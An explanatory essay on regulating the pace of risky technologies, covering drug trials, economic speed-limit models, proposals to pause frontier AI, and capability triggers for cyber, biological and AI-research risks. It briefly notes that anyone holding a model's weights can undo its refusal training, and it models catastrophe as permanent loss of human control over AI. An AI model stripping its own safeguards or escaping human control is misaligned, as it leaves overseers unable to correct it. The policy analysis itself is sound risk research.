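An expert group under Sir Gordon Duff investigated, and the European Medicines Agency issued new guidance in 2007. For high-risk drugs, researchers now consider both the smallest dose likely to have any effect in humans and the largest dose that is harmless to animals, and start from the lower of the two. They usually give the drug to one volunteer first and wait before giving it to the others.

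A pause between doses helps only if someone acts on what they learn during it. In 2016, a volunteer in Rennes, France, was hospitalized during a trial of the drug BIA 10-2474 and died a week later. The morning after he was admitted, staff gave the other volunteers in his group another dose. The European Medicines Agency later revised its guidance on such trials.

The pause must also be long enough for the harm to appear. Attarwala also discusses fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug that killed five patients in a trial in 1993. Earlier trials had lasted four weeks at most and had seemed promising. In the longer trial, the first patient developed liver failure in the thirteenth week. The doctors stopped the drug at once, but others who had already taken it later became seriously ill. Moving up more slowly from one four-week trial to the next would not have revealed this danger. Finding it required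 giving the drug for longer, preferably to very few people.

### A model of speed limits

Doctors running a trial can set the dose themselves, but a government usually has to control a firm that knows more about the technology and has different interests. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask what rule works best for a government in that position.

In the model, a firm chooses the level of a technology in each period and can raise it but never lower it. The technology is either good, so that more is always better for society, or bad, so that more is always worse, and nobody knows which at the start. Information arrives as the level rises and as time passes, and the two can interact. For example, a side effect may become visible only after enough time at a high enough level. The firm knows everything the regulator knows and possibly more. From society's point of view,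 it also takes risks too readily, because it captures an outsized share of the gains or escapes part of the harm.

Here is a small example. Suppose that a year at full scale brings society a benefit of 10 if the technology is good and a loss of 20 if it is bad, and that smaller scales change both in proportion. There is a 70% chance that it is good. Over two years, the best plan for society depends on how the truth comes out:

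| When people learn whether the technology is good | Best plan | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Go to full scale at once | 2 |
| After a year, whether or not anyone uses it | Wait a year, then go to full scale if it is good | 7 |
| As soon as it reaches a tenth of full scale | Go to a tenth, then straight to full scale if it is good | 12.8 |
| After a year at a tenth of full scale or more | Stay at a tenth for a year, then go to full scale if it is good | 6.5 |

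A trial period at limited scale is warranted only in the last row. Suppose the firm receives all of the benefit but bears only a quarter of the harm. Without a rule, it would skip the trial period, because going to full scale at once gives it an expected 11, while starting at a tenth of full scale gives it 7.4.

#### The adaptive speed limit

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose that the regulator first work out what it would do if it controlled the technology itself, using only its own information. That path becomes a cap on the firm, which may stay below it without paying anything but may not exceed it. The cap is adaptive because it depends on what the regulator has learned by each date. In the last row of the table, the cap is a tenth of full scale in the first year. In the second year, it rises to full scale if the results are good and stays at a tenth if they are bad.

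Their first theorem is that no other system of caps, taxes or subsidies has a better worst case, whatever the firm might privately learn and however strong its taste for risk. To see why, suppose the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't. Then no rule can do better than the regulator's own plan, which is worth 6.5 in the example.

The harder part of the proof is showing that the cap never does worse than this when the firm has private information. Under the cap, the firm can depart from the regulator's plan only by going more slowly. In any one year, the firm in the example wants to expand if it thinks the chance that the technology is good is above one in three, while society should want to expand only if the chance is above two in three. If the firm holds back despite its lower threshold, it must have discouraging information, and society gains from its restraint.

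Under this guarantee, a firm that already knows the technology is good still has to spend a year at a tenth of full scale, and society gets 11 over the two years instead of 20. The regulator can't safely lift the cap just because the firm says the technology is good, since a firm that thought the odds were even would also ask to expand. A worst-case rule loses these gains even if such harmful requests are rare.

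The second theorem is about whether a regulator will keep to the rule. A rule is *time-consistent* if the regulator never reaches a point where switching to another rule would do at least as well in every case they still consider possible, and better in some. A rule can fail this test because the firm's behaviour has ruled out the cases that justified it, or because the firm expects the regulator to give way and acts to influence the next rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best worst-case guarantee.

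Any other rule with the same guarantee must have the same cap, with payments added below it. Some of these payments would reward the firm for moving closer to the cap. If a regulator later flattened them, the firm would stop earlier when it had bad news. Because that is better for society, the regulator would always be tempted to make the change, so the firm could not rely on the original rule.

The fixed cap that Martimort and Guillouet studied requires a government to bind its successors, which governments can rarely do. An adaptive speed limit works without that commitment, but the regulator must revise it in response to evidence, not pressure.

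#### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that a technology is either good or bad, and that a bad one does harm from the first unit, so a small trial can settle the question in the example above. This assumption is a poor fit for a technology with a danger threshold, which is good up to some level and harmful beyond it. Five years of safe use below the threshold might reveal nothing about what lies beyond it. In that case, going slowly helps only if a warning appears before the threshold or the first harm is limited.

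The case for going slowly also depends heavily on irreversibility. If the firm in the last row could withdraw a bad technology after the first year, its best plan would be to go to full scale at once, which would be worth 8. The case is therefore weaker for a service that a company can switch off than for a chemical that stays in the soil.

The model has only one firm, so nobody can overtake it while it waits. Competition between developers could change the answer. Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume that the regulator can see how far the firm has gone and stop it from going further. They leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them.

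#### When waiting also buys protection

Waiting can reduce the danger as well as reveal it, since researchers may develop a vaccine, engineers may find a safer design, or legislators may update the law. Koh and Sanguanmoo add this to the model by giving a bad technology some chance of becoming good in each period. They assume this chance is no higher at large scales than at small ones, because harms from a widely used technology are harder to fix. Both theorems still hold with this addition.

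Suppose nobody can learn anything more about the technology in the example. Going to full scale at once is worth 2. Now suppose a year without expansion gives researchers a 20% chance of making a bad technology safe, and they have no such chance once it is at full scale. The probability that the technology is good then rises to 76% during that year, and waiting is worth 2.8, even though only one year of benefits remains. This gain depends on people using the year to develop protections.

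### Quotas and regulatory sandboxes

In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) had earlier studied a firm that learns only as it develops its technology. Their main model does not include time, so the rule they recommend limits the level of development, not its speed. The firm pays a fixed fee to take part and can then develop the technology at no further charge, up to a hard quota.

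The paper compares this to a regulatory sandbox, which lets firms test new products within set limits without meeting all the usual rules. By 2020, regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had set up some form of sandbox for financial technology, and the European Union's AI Act requires its member states to set them up for AI. Because the firm pays nothing extra for each step below the quota, it is free to stop if it discovers a problem, and otherwise it must stop when it reaches the quota.

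A tax that rises steadily with the level of development only raises how confident a firm must be to continue, and the firm can become that confident just because nothing bad has happened. Suppose that a dangerous technology would probably have caused an accident by now, and none has happened. The firm becomes a little more optimistic and takes another step, then does the same again. At each point it may be just confident enough to continue, while society, holding the same belief, would want it to stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism and show that, without a quota, it can lead to losses without limit even when the firm is averse to risk.

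The analysis also covers a regulator who learns as development continues. The quota then depends on the regulator's own beliefs, rising with reassuring evidence and falling with worrying evidence. The firm's claims about what it knows do not affect it. A regulator without independent expertise therefore has no good basis for raising the quota, which could hold back a safe technology for a long time.

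The 2026 paper adds time, so the quota becomes a cap that can rise or stay the same over the years. The earlier model has one advantage for technologies with dangerous thresholds. It requires only that, for any given degree of optimism, there is a single best level of the technology and that outcomes get worse the further the level is from it. More of the technology doesn't have to be always better or always worse.

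### Does time or use reveal the harm?

Two papers on AI policy reach nearly opposite conclusions about the speed of adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue that society should adopt a powerful and possibly dangerous technology gradually. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, they argue, society should adopt the technology more slowly the faster it improves. Gans (2025), in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that learning about harms is generally a reason to adopt AI faster.

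Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the risks at a pace that doesn't depend on anyone's decisions, while Gans assumes that learning happens only if people adopt the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) explain this difference, and Gan (2026) draws the same contrast in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

This is Hanemann's distinction between independent learning and learning through use, and it explains the advice in both papers. Waiting is worthwhile if learning is independent of use, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, but it only postpones the benefits if people learn through use, as Gans assumes. Gans's case is also stronger if people can reverse adoption, since they can then act on what they learn.

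Neither assumption fits every danger. Faster adoption of leaded petrol would have poisoned more people without teaching anyone much, because nobody could yet measure the harm. The first warning about CFCs, by contrast, came from laboratory chemistry.

The TGN1412 trial shows that the boundary between what can be learned in the laboratory and what can be learned only in people can move. Before the trial, giving the antibody to people seemed to be the only way to learn how they would react. Afterwards, scientists produced a similar reaction in human cells in the laboratory by fixing the antibody to a surface, a test that nobody had known to run before the trial.

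For AI, the answer probably differs from one harm to another. Before releasing a model, a developer can test whether it gives useful help with a biological weapon, so it makes sense to wait for the result. The effects of relying on a chatbot for years are much harder to learn without letting people use it. Gans's argument is most persuasive for this second kind of harm, if the harm is mild at first and somebody is measuring it. It is much less persuasive for a harm that could be catastrophic the first time it appears.

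### The debate on pacing frontier AI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that slower gains in capability could allow an extra year or two for safety work, which includes alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and interpretability (understanding what happens inside them). He proposed placing outside evaluators within AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the outside evaluators and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had promised to do the same.

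One argument for slowing a technology's development is that laws can take years to pass, and a slower pace could give them time to take effect. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow. He writes that in four years, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had published more specific proposals in August. Its options included temporarily pausing improvements to the most capable models and reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research. It also suggested that companies could be restricted to older models for AI research, or that outside assessors could enforce a limit, such as 1% a month, on each company's risk of causing a catastrophe.

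There are serious objections to slowing down. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that a foreign rival would need only about a year to catch up if the leading country's developers stopped. Companies may also accumulate unused computing power during a pause, which could make progress dangerously fast once the pause ends. And if the systems already in use are dangerous, a slower advance delays the better ones that would replace them.

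Others doubt that the time for restraint has come. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Koh and Sanguanmoo, who favour speed limits in principle, wrote in June 2026 that this request looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. Incidents shortly afterwards led OpenAI to pause some of its training that summer. Three years without significant harm is also evidence only about the capability levels developers had reached by then.

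#### Six rules for slowing down

The economist Li Gan compares several of these proposals in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly every mental task. Following the AI Futures Project, he assumes that this period would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. Both figures are that group's judgments. Surveys of AI researchers, which ask somewhat different questions, give median estimates of 5% to 10% for the risk of catastrophe.

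In the model, the risk of catastrophe per month is:

(h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

Here h is the monthly risk from using a model of the current capability, and k is the risk from each unit of new capability, much like the hazard rate of a step towards an unknown threshold. "Pace" is the capability gained per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both risks by the same proportion.

Slowing down spreads the risk from new capability over more months but does not reduce its total. It also prolongs the risk from models already in use. Gan assumes the two sources contribute equally at full speed. If a regulator doubled the time spent at every level and nobody used the extra time to produce more protection, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75% to 87.5%. In this model, slowing down therefore helps mainly by allowing more time for safety research.

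Gan studies six rules. The table gives their effect if safety research achieves nothing at all, with settings that delay some stage of development by about a year, except for the safety floor, which delays nothing, and the risk ceiling:

| Rule | What the developer must do | Change in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research | Up 5.4 percentage points |
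| Research-model lag | Use only older models for research on capability | Up 16.8 points |
| Safety floor | Move computing power from customers to safety research, without slowing development | None |
| Pause for customers | Stop all research and serve customers | Down 4.7 points if it starts at once |
| Pause with safety research | Stop capability research and give its computing power to safety research | Down 4.7 points if it starts at once |
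| Risk ceiling | Slow down whenever the monthly risk would exceed a limit | Development cannot finish under the ceiling |

A pause can help even when nobody learns anything from it, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the developer later passes more quickly through the most dangerous levels of capability. A pause that starts after about month 13 does harm, because the developer then spends a year with a model that is already dangerous. Even the gain from an early pause depends on the assumption that a unit of new capability is no more dangerous when it arrives quickly, which critics of pauses doubt.

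If safety research works as well as the AI Futures Project's figures imply, an early pause with safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 20%. Gan also tried ten assumptions about how safety research works. Across these, the pause with safety research reduced the risk by 21 to 68 percentage points, and the compute floors reduced it by 15 to 71. The other two results were less dependable. The effect of the research-model lag ranged from a 36-point reduction to a 12-point increase, and that of the risk ceiling from a 74-point reduction to a 24-point increase.

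#### Promising both safety and speed

If safety research turns out to be weak, a developer on a fixed schedule still delivers each capability on time but at a higher risk, while a developer under a risk ceiling limits the monthly risk but falls behind schedule. In Gan's scenario, the ceiling delays development by 12 months if safety research works as expected, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A rival who needs a year to catch up would overtake the developer in the last two cases.

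Gan therefore asks when a regulator can promise both a ceiling on risk and a maximum delay of 12 months. Without any protection, the final model's risk is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety knowledge must halve it nearly six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the total is about 17 months. Development may last 30 months at most. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as expected, the halvings would take longer than that, and the regulator could not keep both promises under any rule.

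A "learn, then replay" policy comes close to this minimum. The developer spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows the original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so development needs only an eighth of the available computing power instead of half, and the rest can go to more safety research. The developer keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as expected. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. The delay eliminates 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the services that customers would have received in the first two years.

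These results depend heavily on whether lessons from today's models still protect against later ones. If they do, a year's pause works best at the start. If half the knowledge becomes useless by the end and research on stronger models is three times as productive, the pause works best after about nine months. Waiting then lowers the risk only slightly, from 30% to 27%, and the developer can exceed the ceiling before a late pause begins.

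The regulator in Gan's model also knows how dangerous each level of capability is and is unsure only how productive safety research is. Real regulators know neither, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. The model is therefore more useful for showing what regulators would need to know to set a pacing policy than for predicting what the policy would achieve.

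Developers can also get computing power for more safety research by taking it from customers instead of slowing development. In the companion paper, Gan finds that doing so, mostly early in an 18-month period, could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any capability. Customers would lose 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received in that period. For the same loss of services, the best tested rule that also slowed development reduced the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point. Either approach requires someone to check that computing power labelled as safety research isn't advancing capability, and a single experiment can advance both safety and capability.

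## Setting triggers early enough to act on them

Slowing a technology down has a cost every year, whether or not danger is near. Regulators and companies can instead let it advance until some measurement reaches a value they chose beforehand, and only then require more protection. A *trigger* is a measured value, fixed in advance, at which a stated protective action must begin. Whoever sets one has to specify:

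- the outcome they fear
- a *proxy*, which is something they can measure in place of the danger itself
- the value of the proxy at which they will act
- the action they will take
- the *lead time*, which is the time between deciding on a protection and having it in place.

A trigger set at the dangerous threshold comes too late because controls take time to put in place. If a flood wall takes ten years to build, the decision to build it has to come at least ten years before the old wall becomes too low.

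### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

Britain took 30 years after the floods of 1953 to plan and build the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in east London, and the improved walls around it (Ramsbottom and Reeder, *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, 2008). The next upgrade has to allow for a rising sea, but nobody knows how fast it will rise. The current plan assumes a rise of 90 centimetres by 2100 but can adapt to as much as 2.7 metres, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016). Building for 2.7 metres now could waste a great deal of money, but building only for 90 centimetres could leave the city exposed to flooding.

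The planners therefore tied each piece of work to a measurement. For the walls downstream of the barrier, the danger is a storm tide spilling over the top. The proxy is the water level at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, that the tide has a 0.1% chance of exceeding in any year. *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives the critical value as 5.24 metres above the standard British reference height. The action is to raise the walls by 0.3 or 0.6 metres, depending on the place, and build new defences at Gravesend.

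The higher walls must be ready when the water level reaches that value, so the planners work backwards from it:

decision date = predicted date of reaching the critical value − lead time

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the water level is 30 centimetres below its critical value and rising by 6 millimetres a year. It will reach that value in 50 years, so if the work takes 30 years, the decision is due in 20. If the rise speeds up to 10 millimetres a year, only 30 years remain and the decision is due now. To allow for such surprises, Ramsbottom and Reeder recommend using the early end of the range of predicted dates instead of the best estimate. In their own example, faster-rising water moves the decision to raise the downstream walls from 2030 to 2015, and the decision to build a permanent barrage from 2120 to 2090.

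Some of the plan's real dates have since moved. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its guidance *Taking an adaptive approach*. Its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100) monitoring reviews* reports that the 2021 review found the sea rising faster than before and the defences deteriorating faster. The agency brought the deadline for upgrading the walls upstream of the barrier forward from 2065 to 2050, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

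Other dates moved because the planners changed their estimate of the lead time. The Agency now has to choose a replacement or upgrade for the Thames Barrier by 2040 instead of 2050 because, it says, of the time needed for planning and approval. The work must be in operation by 2070, so the change allows 30 years instead of 20. The deadline for raising the downstream walls is still 2040, but the Agency now expects the planning to take 10 to 15 years instead of 5. Planning therefore has to start by 2030 at the latest, and perhaps by 2025.

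The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that the required wall heights will stay the same even if the deadlines move. People who disagree about how fast the sea will rise can therefore still agree on what to build and at what water level they will need it. But to keep its seven options for the barrier open, the Agency needs rights to the land for all of them, in an area where demand for land is very high.

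Ramsbottom and Reeder warn that monitoring may not detect a change until it is too late to respond. They therefore advise planners to stay in close touch with the scientists who forecast the change. They also suggest doing some of the design work early, which shortens the lead time.

The Thames planners can measure how high a wall is, so they know fairly well what water level would be dangerous and are mainly unsure when the water will reach it. With a new technology, the dangerous level itself may be unknown.

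### If-then commitments for AI

AI developers began to publish triggers of their own in 2023. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, describes their general form as an *if-then commitment*, a promise that if an AI model has a stated capability, stated protections must be in place. If the protections are not ready, the developer must delay releasing the model or stop developing it. Karnofsky helped develop the idea. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

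His main example concerns advice on chemical and biological weapons. The "if" part is a model that can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of producing and releasing a weapon that causes catastrophic damage. Karnofsky imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise. The "then" part has two conditions:

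- The developer may release the model only in ways that would reliably prevent a determined person from getting such advice out of it.
- The developer may store the model only where a terrorist would be very unlikely to obtain its weights.

The second condition is necessary because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not release the model or even keep it.

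Karnofsky thinks such a promise could appeal to people who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive. Those who expect it soon would get strong protections soon, while those who expect it late or never would have to accept little more than regular testing. But this works only if both sides trust the tests, so part of their disagreement is likely to become an argument about what the tests show.

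The ideal test would have ordinary people try to make a weapon, some with the model's help and some without, but nobody can run that experiment safely. Researchers can instead have volunteers do harmless laboratory work that is difficult in similar ways, but this is slow and expensive. Most tests therefore use much easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that does badly on an easy test probably could not coach someone through the whole task, but the developer learns much less from a good result, because the real task is harder.

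#### Leaving a buffer

A developer also needs to act before a model reaches the dangerous capability. Karnofsky quotes an early version of Anthropic's policy that built in a buffer for this. The company planned to test its models each time their "effective compute", which combines computation with improvements in how efficiently developers use it, had grown fourfold. It tried to design the tests so that a model would pass them, triggering stronger protections, at about a sixth of the effective compute that would make it dangerous.

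The buffer had to be larger than the interval between tests. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute and that a sixfold buffer sets the trigger at 100. If the model is tested at every fourfold increase and a test at 99 units finds nothing, the next test comes at 396, which is past the trigger but still only two thirds of the dangerous level. If it were tested at every eightfold increase, the next test would come at 792, when the model was already dangerous.

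This arrangement depends on knowing roughly how much effective compute separates a model that passes a test from one that is dangerous. Anthropic could choose a sixfold buffer, but it could not measure whether its tests provided that much.

#### The limits of the approach

Commitments of this kind are now common. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 12 companies' safety policies by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Nine policies included capability thresholds, nine included conditions for halting a release, and eight included conditions for halting development.

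Karnofsky thinks the approach works best for rare, discrete catastrophes that people can prevent, and that it is much less suitable for harm that builds up over many small incidents, as it did with leaded petrol. People may do better to notice and respond to that kind of harm as it happens.

He also expects competition to undermine voluntary promises in the long run, so he favours regulation eventually. Until then, he suggests, a commitment could include an escape clause for a company whose less careful rival is about to overtake it. The clause makes the promise easier to sign but weakens it when competition is fiercest.

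### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

Karnofsky doesn't specify exactly how much damage counts as catastrophic, and his 10% is only an example. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that a company should first decide how much risk is acceptable and then work out which capabilities would raise the risk above that level.

Older industries often set such limits directly. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per hour of flight. British nuclear regulators treat a plant as unacceptable if its yearly risk of killing a member of the public is above one in 10,000, and as broadly acceptable if it is below one in a million. In many industries, operators whose risk falls between two such limits must keep reducing it until further reductions would cost far more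 than they are worth.

For AI, Koessler and colleagues compare three kinds of threshold:

| Threshold | What it limits | Main weakness | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | The estimated likelihood and severity of harm | Estimates are still very unreliable | Help to choose capability thresholds |
| Capability | What a model can do | Harm also depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself | Main trigger for stronger protections |
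| Compute | The amount of computation used to train a model | Only loosely related to harm | First filter, to pick out models that need a closer look |

Risk thresholds let people measure every danger in the same units. If a company sets its cyber and biological thresholds separately, it may tolerate far more expected deaths from one than from the other without noticing. Fixing a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate. But the company then has a motive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions about AI without determining them, at least until the estimates improve.

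The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known compute threshold. It classes a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and intrusion.

A fixed number of operations becomes a worse measure of danger as training methods improve. Anthropic's policy, which Anterola and colleagues quote, includes an example in which algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, if a model takes 10²⁵ operations to train today, an equally dangerous one would take about a ninth as many in two years, far below the EU's threshold. Developers who use more computation for ordinary purposes will also cross the threshold with models that pose little danger.

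Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses while it works. In cyber tests that Anterola and colleagues describe, models performed up to 59% better when they could process 100 million tokens, the units of text they read and write, instead of 10 million. The improvement showed no sign of levelling off. Two users can therefore get quite different capabilities from the same model, depending on how much they are willing to spend.

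Compute has the advantage that a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, whereas it can test capabilities only once a model exists. This makes compute useful for deciding early which models to examine, but it is the least informative measure of danger and so a poor basis for deciding which models are safe.

### A cyber trigger based on expected harm

Anterola and colleagues try to carry out what Koessler and colleagues recommend. They want a minimum trigger that every major AI company could share, because companies now use different definitions and often test their models in private. For deliberate misuse, they begin with the expected harm from each kind of attack:

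expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They estimate how much harm AI adds to each kind of attack and sum the results. For cybercrime, they start from an estimate that it already costs the world about $500 billion a year, and divide this among ten kinds of attack. They then consider what would happen if the public had access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. These are three of the ten calculations:

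| Kind of attack | Extra attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing passwords and accounts | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Email fraud against businesses | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |

The total for all ten is $67.9 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues compare this with $1 billion, the amount of damage at which an incident counts as catastrophic under a Californian law. To bring the added harm down to that level, safeguards would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them. The comparison is loose, because the law's figure is for a single incident and theirs is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes.

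The 60% in the last row comes from a test in which a model tries to carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 out of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 out of 10. No model before 2026 had completed it. Anterola and colleagues propose that companies strengthen their safeguards once a model completes the attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, in a fixed test set-up with 100 million tokens. This shared trigger would have covered both models. OpenAI already had a cyber threshold and applied it to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic had none to apply to Mythos Preview.

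#### How far the calculation supports the trigger

The trigger does not follow from the dollar figure. Anterola and colleagues say they would keep it even if the harm estimates changed, because the first complete attack marks a real change in what models can do. By their calculation, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion of harm a year, mostly through simpler crimes. If $1 billion were the limit, companies would have needed strong safeguards well before the first complete attack. The calculation is more useful for setting how tightly a company must restrict access than for deciding when the restrictions should start.

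The total is also very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues chose illustrative values for the numbers of extra attempts, the division of the $500 billion and most of the success rates. The $500 billion estimate could be as low as $100 billion or as high as $1 trillion, which would put the added harm between $13.6 billion and $135.8 billion.

The estimate leaves out any benefit from AI that helps defenders, which makes the total too high. But it also counts only the extra attacks, not any improvement in attacks that would have happened anyway. It assumes 50,000 ransomware attacks on large companies a year, half of which succeed. If AI raised the success rate of those attacks to 60%, that would add another $20 billion to the total, more than the $12 billion the estimate counts for this kind of attack.

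The proposed test needs more than the ten attempts that researchers gave most of the models. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky run doesn't decide the result. But with the type of interval they use, a single success in any number of attempts meets that condition. The larger danger is wrongly clearing a model. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. By the rule of three, it takes about 60 failures in a row to rule out a success rate that high.

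### Why biology has no figure yet

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological weapons but do not give a number. Cybercrime is common enough for researchers to check their estimates against police reports, surveys and simulated attacks. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can observe how many people attempt one, how often they succeed, or how much harm a success would do. Experts can estimate these quantities but cannot check their estimates against actual outcomes.

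The chance of success is particularly hard to estimate because an attack has several stages, from planning to release, and the attacker must get through all of them. If there were six stages, each with a 50% chance of success, the attack would succeed 1.6% of the time. An AI model that made the planning stage certain to succeed would double this to 3.1%. But if a stage that requires hands-on skill had only a 1% chance of success, the attack could succeed at most 1% of the time, however good the advice on the other stages.

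This is why a high score on a biology test may be a poor measure of the danger. Models already do very well on questions about planning, and Anterola and colleagues think the main barriers are the physical stages and those that depend on laboratory experience. No existing test covers the whole chain in a form that several organisations have checked and that models have not yet mastered. A 2024 study by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without AI, but it rated whole plans rather than separate stages, and the models it tested are now old.

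The barriers may also be weaker than a simple multiplication suggests. An attacker who can try several routes through a stage has a better chance of passing it than any one route offers. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 19%. Laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design may also reduce the need for hands-on experience.

Anterola and colleagues describe the evidence that a future trigger would need. Experts would estimate how much a model improves the chance of success at each stage of an attack, and researchers would combine these estimates, including their uncertainties. The trigger would apply if the overall chance of success had risen by a ratio fixed in advance, perhaps twofold, and if the improvement came from the stages that now hold attackers back. Until someone produces those estimates, companies have to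 rely on broader judgments about whether a model gives attackers meaningful help.

### A trigger based on the speed of progress

For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger based on the speed of progress rather than an estimate of harm, because the danger is that progress could become too fast for safety work and other defences to keep up. The trigger is met when a company's models improve at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months.

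They derive it from existing company policies. OpenAI's policy refers to progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, and Anthropic's refers to double the normal rate, which they take to mean over a year. If "several" means three, both policies describe 12 months of extra progress, because OpenAI's implies 15 months' worth of normal progress in three months and Anthropic's implies 24 months' worth in 12.

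One test compares Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with Mythos Preview, which followed 134 days later. The score on an index that combines many tests of AI capability rose from 145 to 161, a rate of about 44 points a year. The earlier trend was about 16 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast, well short of five times.

This trigger is easier to check than an estimate of harm, but it measures only past progress. By the time a company has confirmed three months of progress at five times the normal speed, its models have already made 15 months' worth of normal progress. If the safeguards then take another three months to prepare, the models may advance by the same amount again in the meantime.

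### Lead times when capabilities keep doubling

The Thames planners can allow for the lead time by subtraction. If the sea rises by a centimetre a year and a wall takes 20 years to build, they must decide when the water is still 20 centimetres below its critical level. When a capability keeps doubling, the planner has to divide instead:

trigger = threshold ÷ (2^(lead time ÷ doubling time) × error factor)

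The power of two is the factor by which the capability will grow while people prepare the protection. The error factor is an extra safety margin in case the threshold is lower than they think or the measurements are too optimistic.

To illustrate, suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can complete on its own a task that would take a skilled person 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work. Nobody has shown that danger begins there. Suppose also that the protection takes eight months to prepare and that the error factor is 2:

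| Doubling time | Growth in eight months | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.2 times | 36 hours |
| 4 months | 4 times | 20 hours |
| 3 months | 6.3 times | 13 hours |

All three doubling times have some support. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes 50% of the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over 2019 to 2025. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of about four months, using tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

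Overestimating the doubling time can use up the whole safety margin. Suppose a developer expects capabilities to double every seven months and sets its trigger at 36 hours, but they actually double every three months. Its models will go from 36 to 160 hours in a little over six months, so the protection will be late even if the developer was right that the threshold is 160 hours. If the threshold is 80 hours, the models will reach it less than three and a half months after the trigger.

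The interval between tests also adds to the lead time, because a model may pass the trigger just after a test. If the developer tests every three months and the doubling time is four months, it should plan for a lead time of 11 months. This lowers the trigger from 20 hours to 12.

#### The ceiling on METR's measurements

In May 2026 METR said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Anterola and colleagues explain that only a few of the tasks are still too hard for the best models. A developer using these measurements could not reliably tell whether a model had reached the 20-hour or 36-hour trigger. It could check only the 13-hour trigger, which models have probably already passed. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and METR put Mythos Preview at 16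 hours or more. In June METR described its figures for OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

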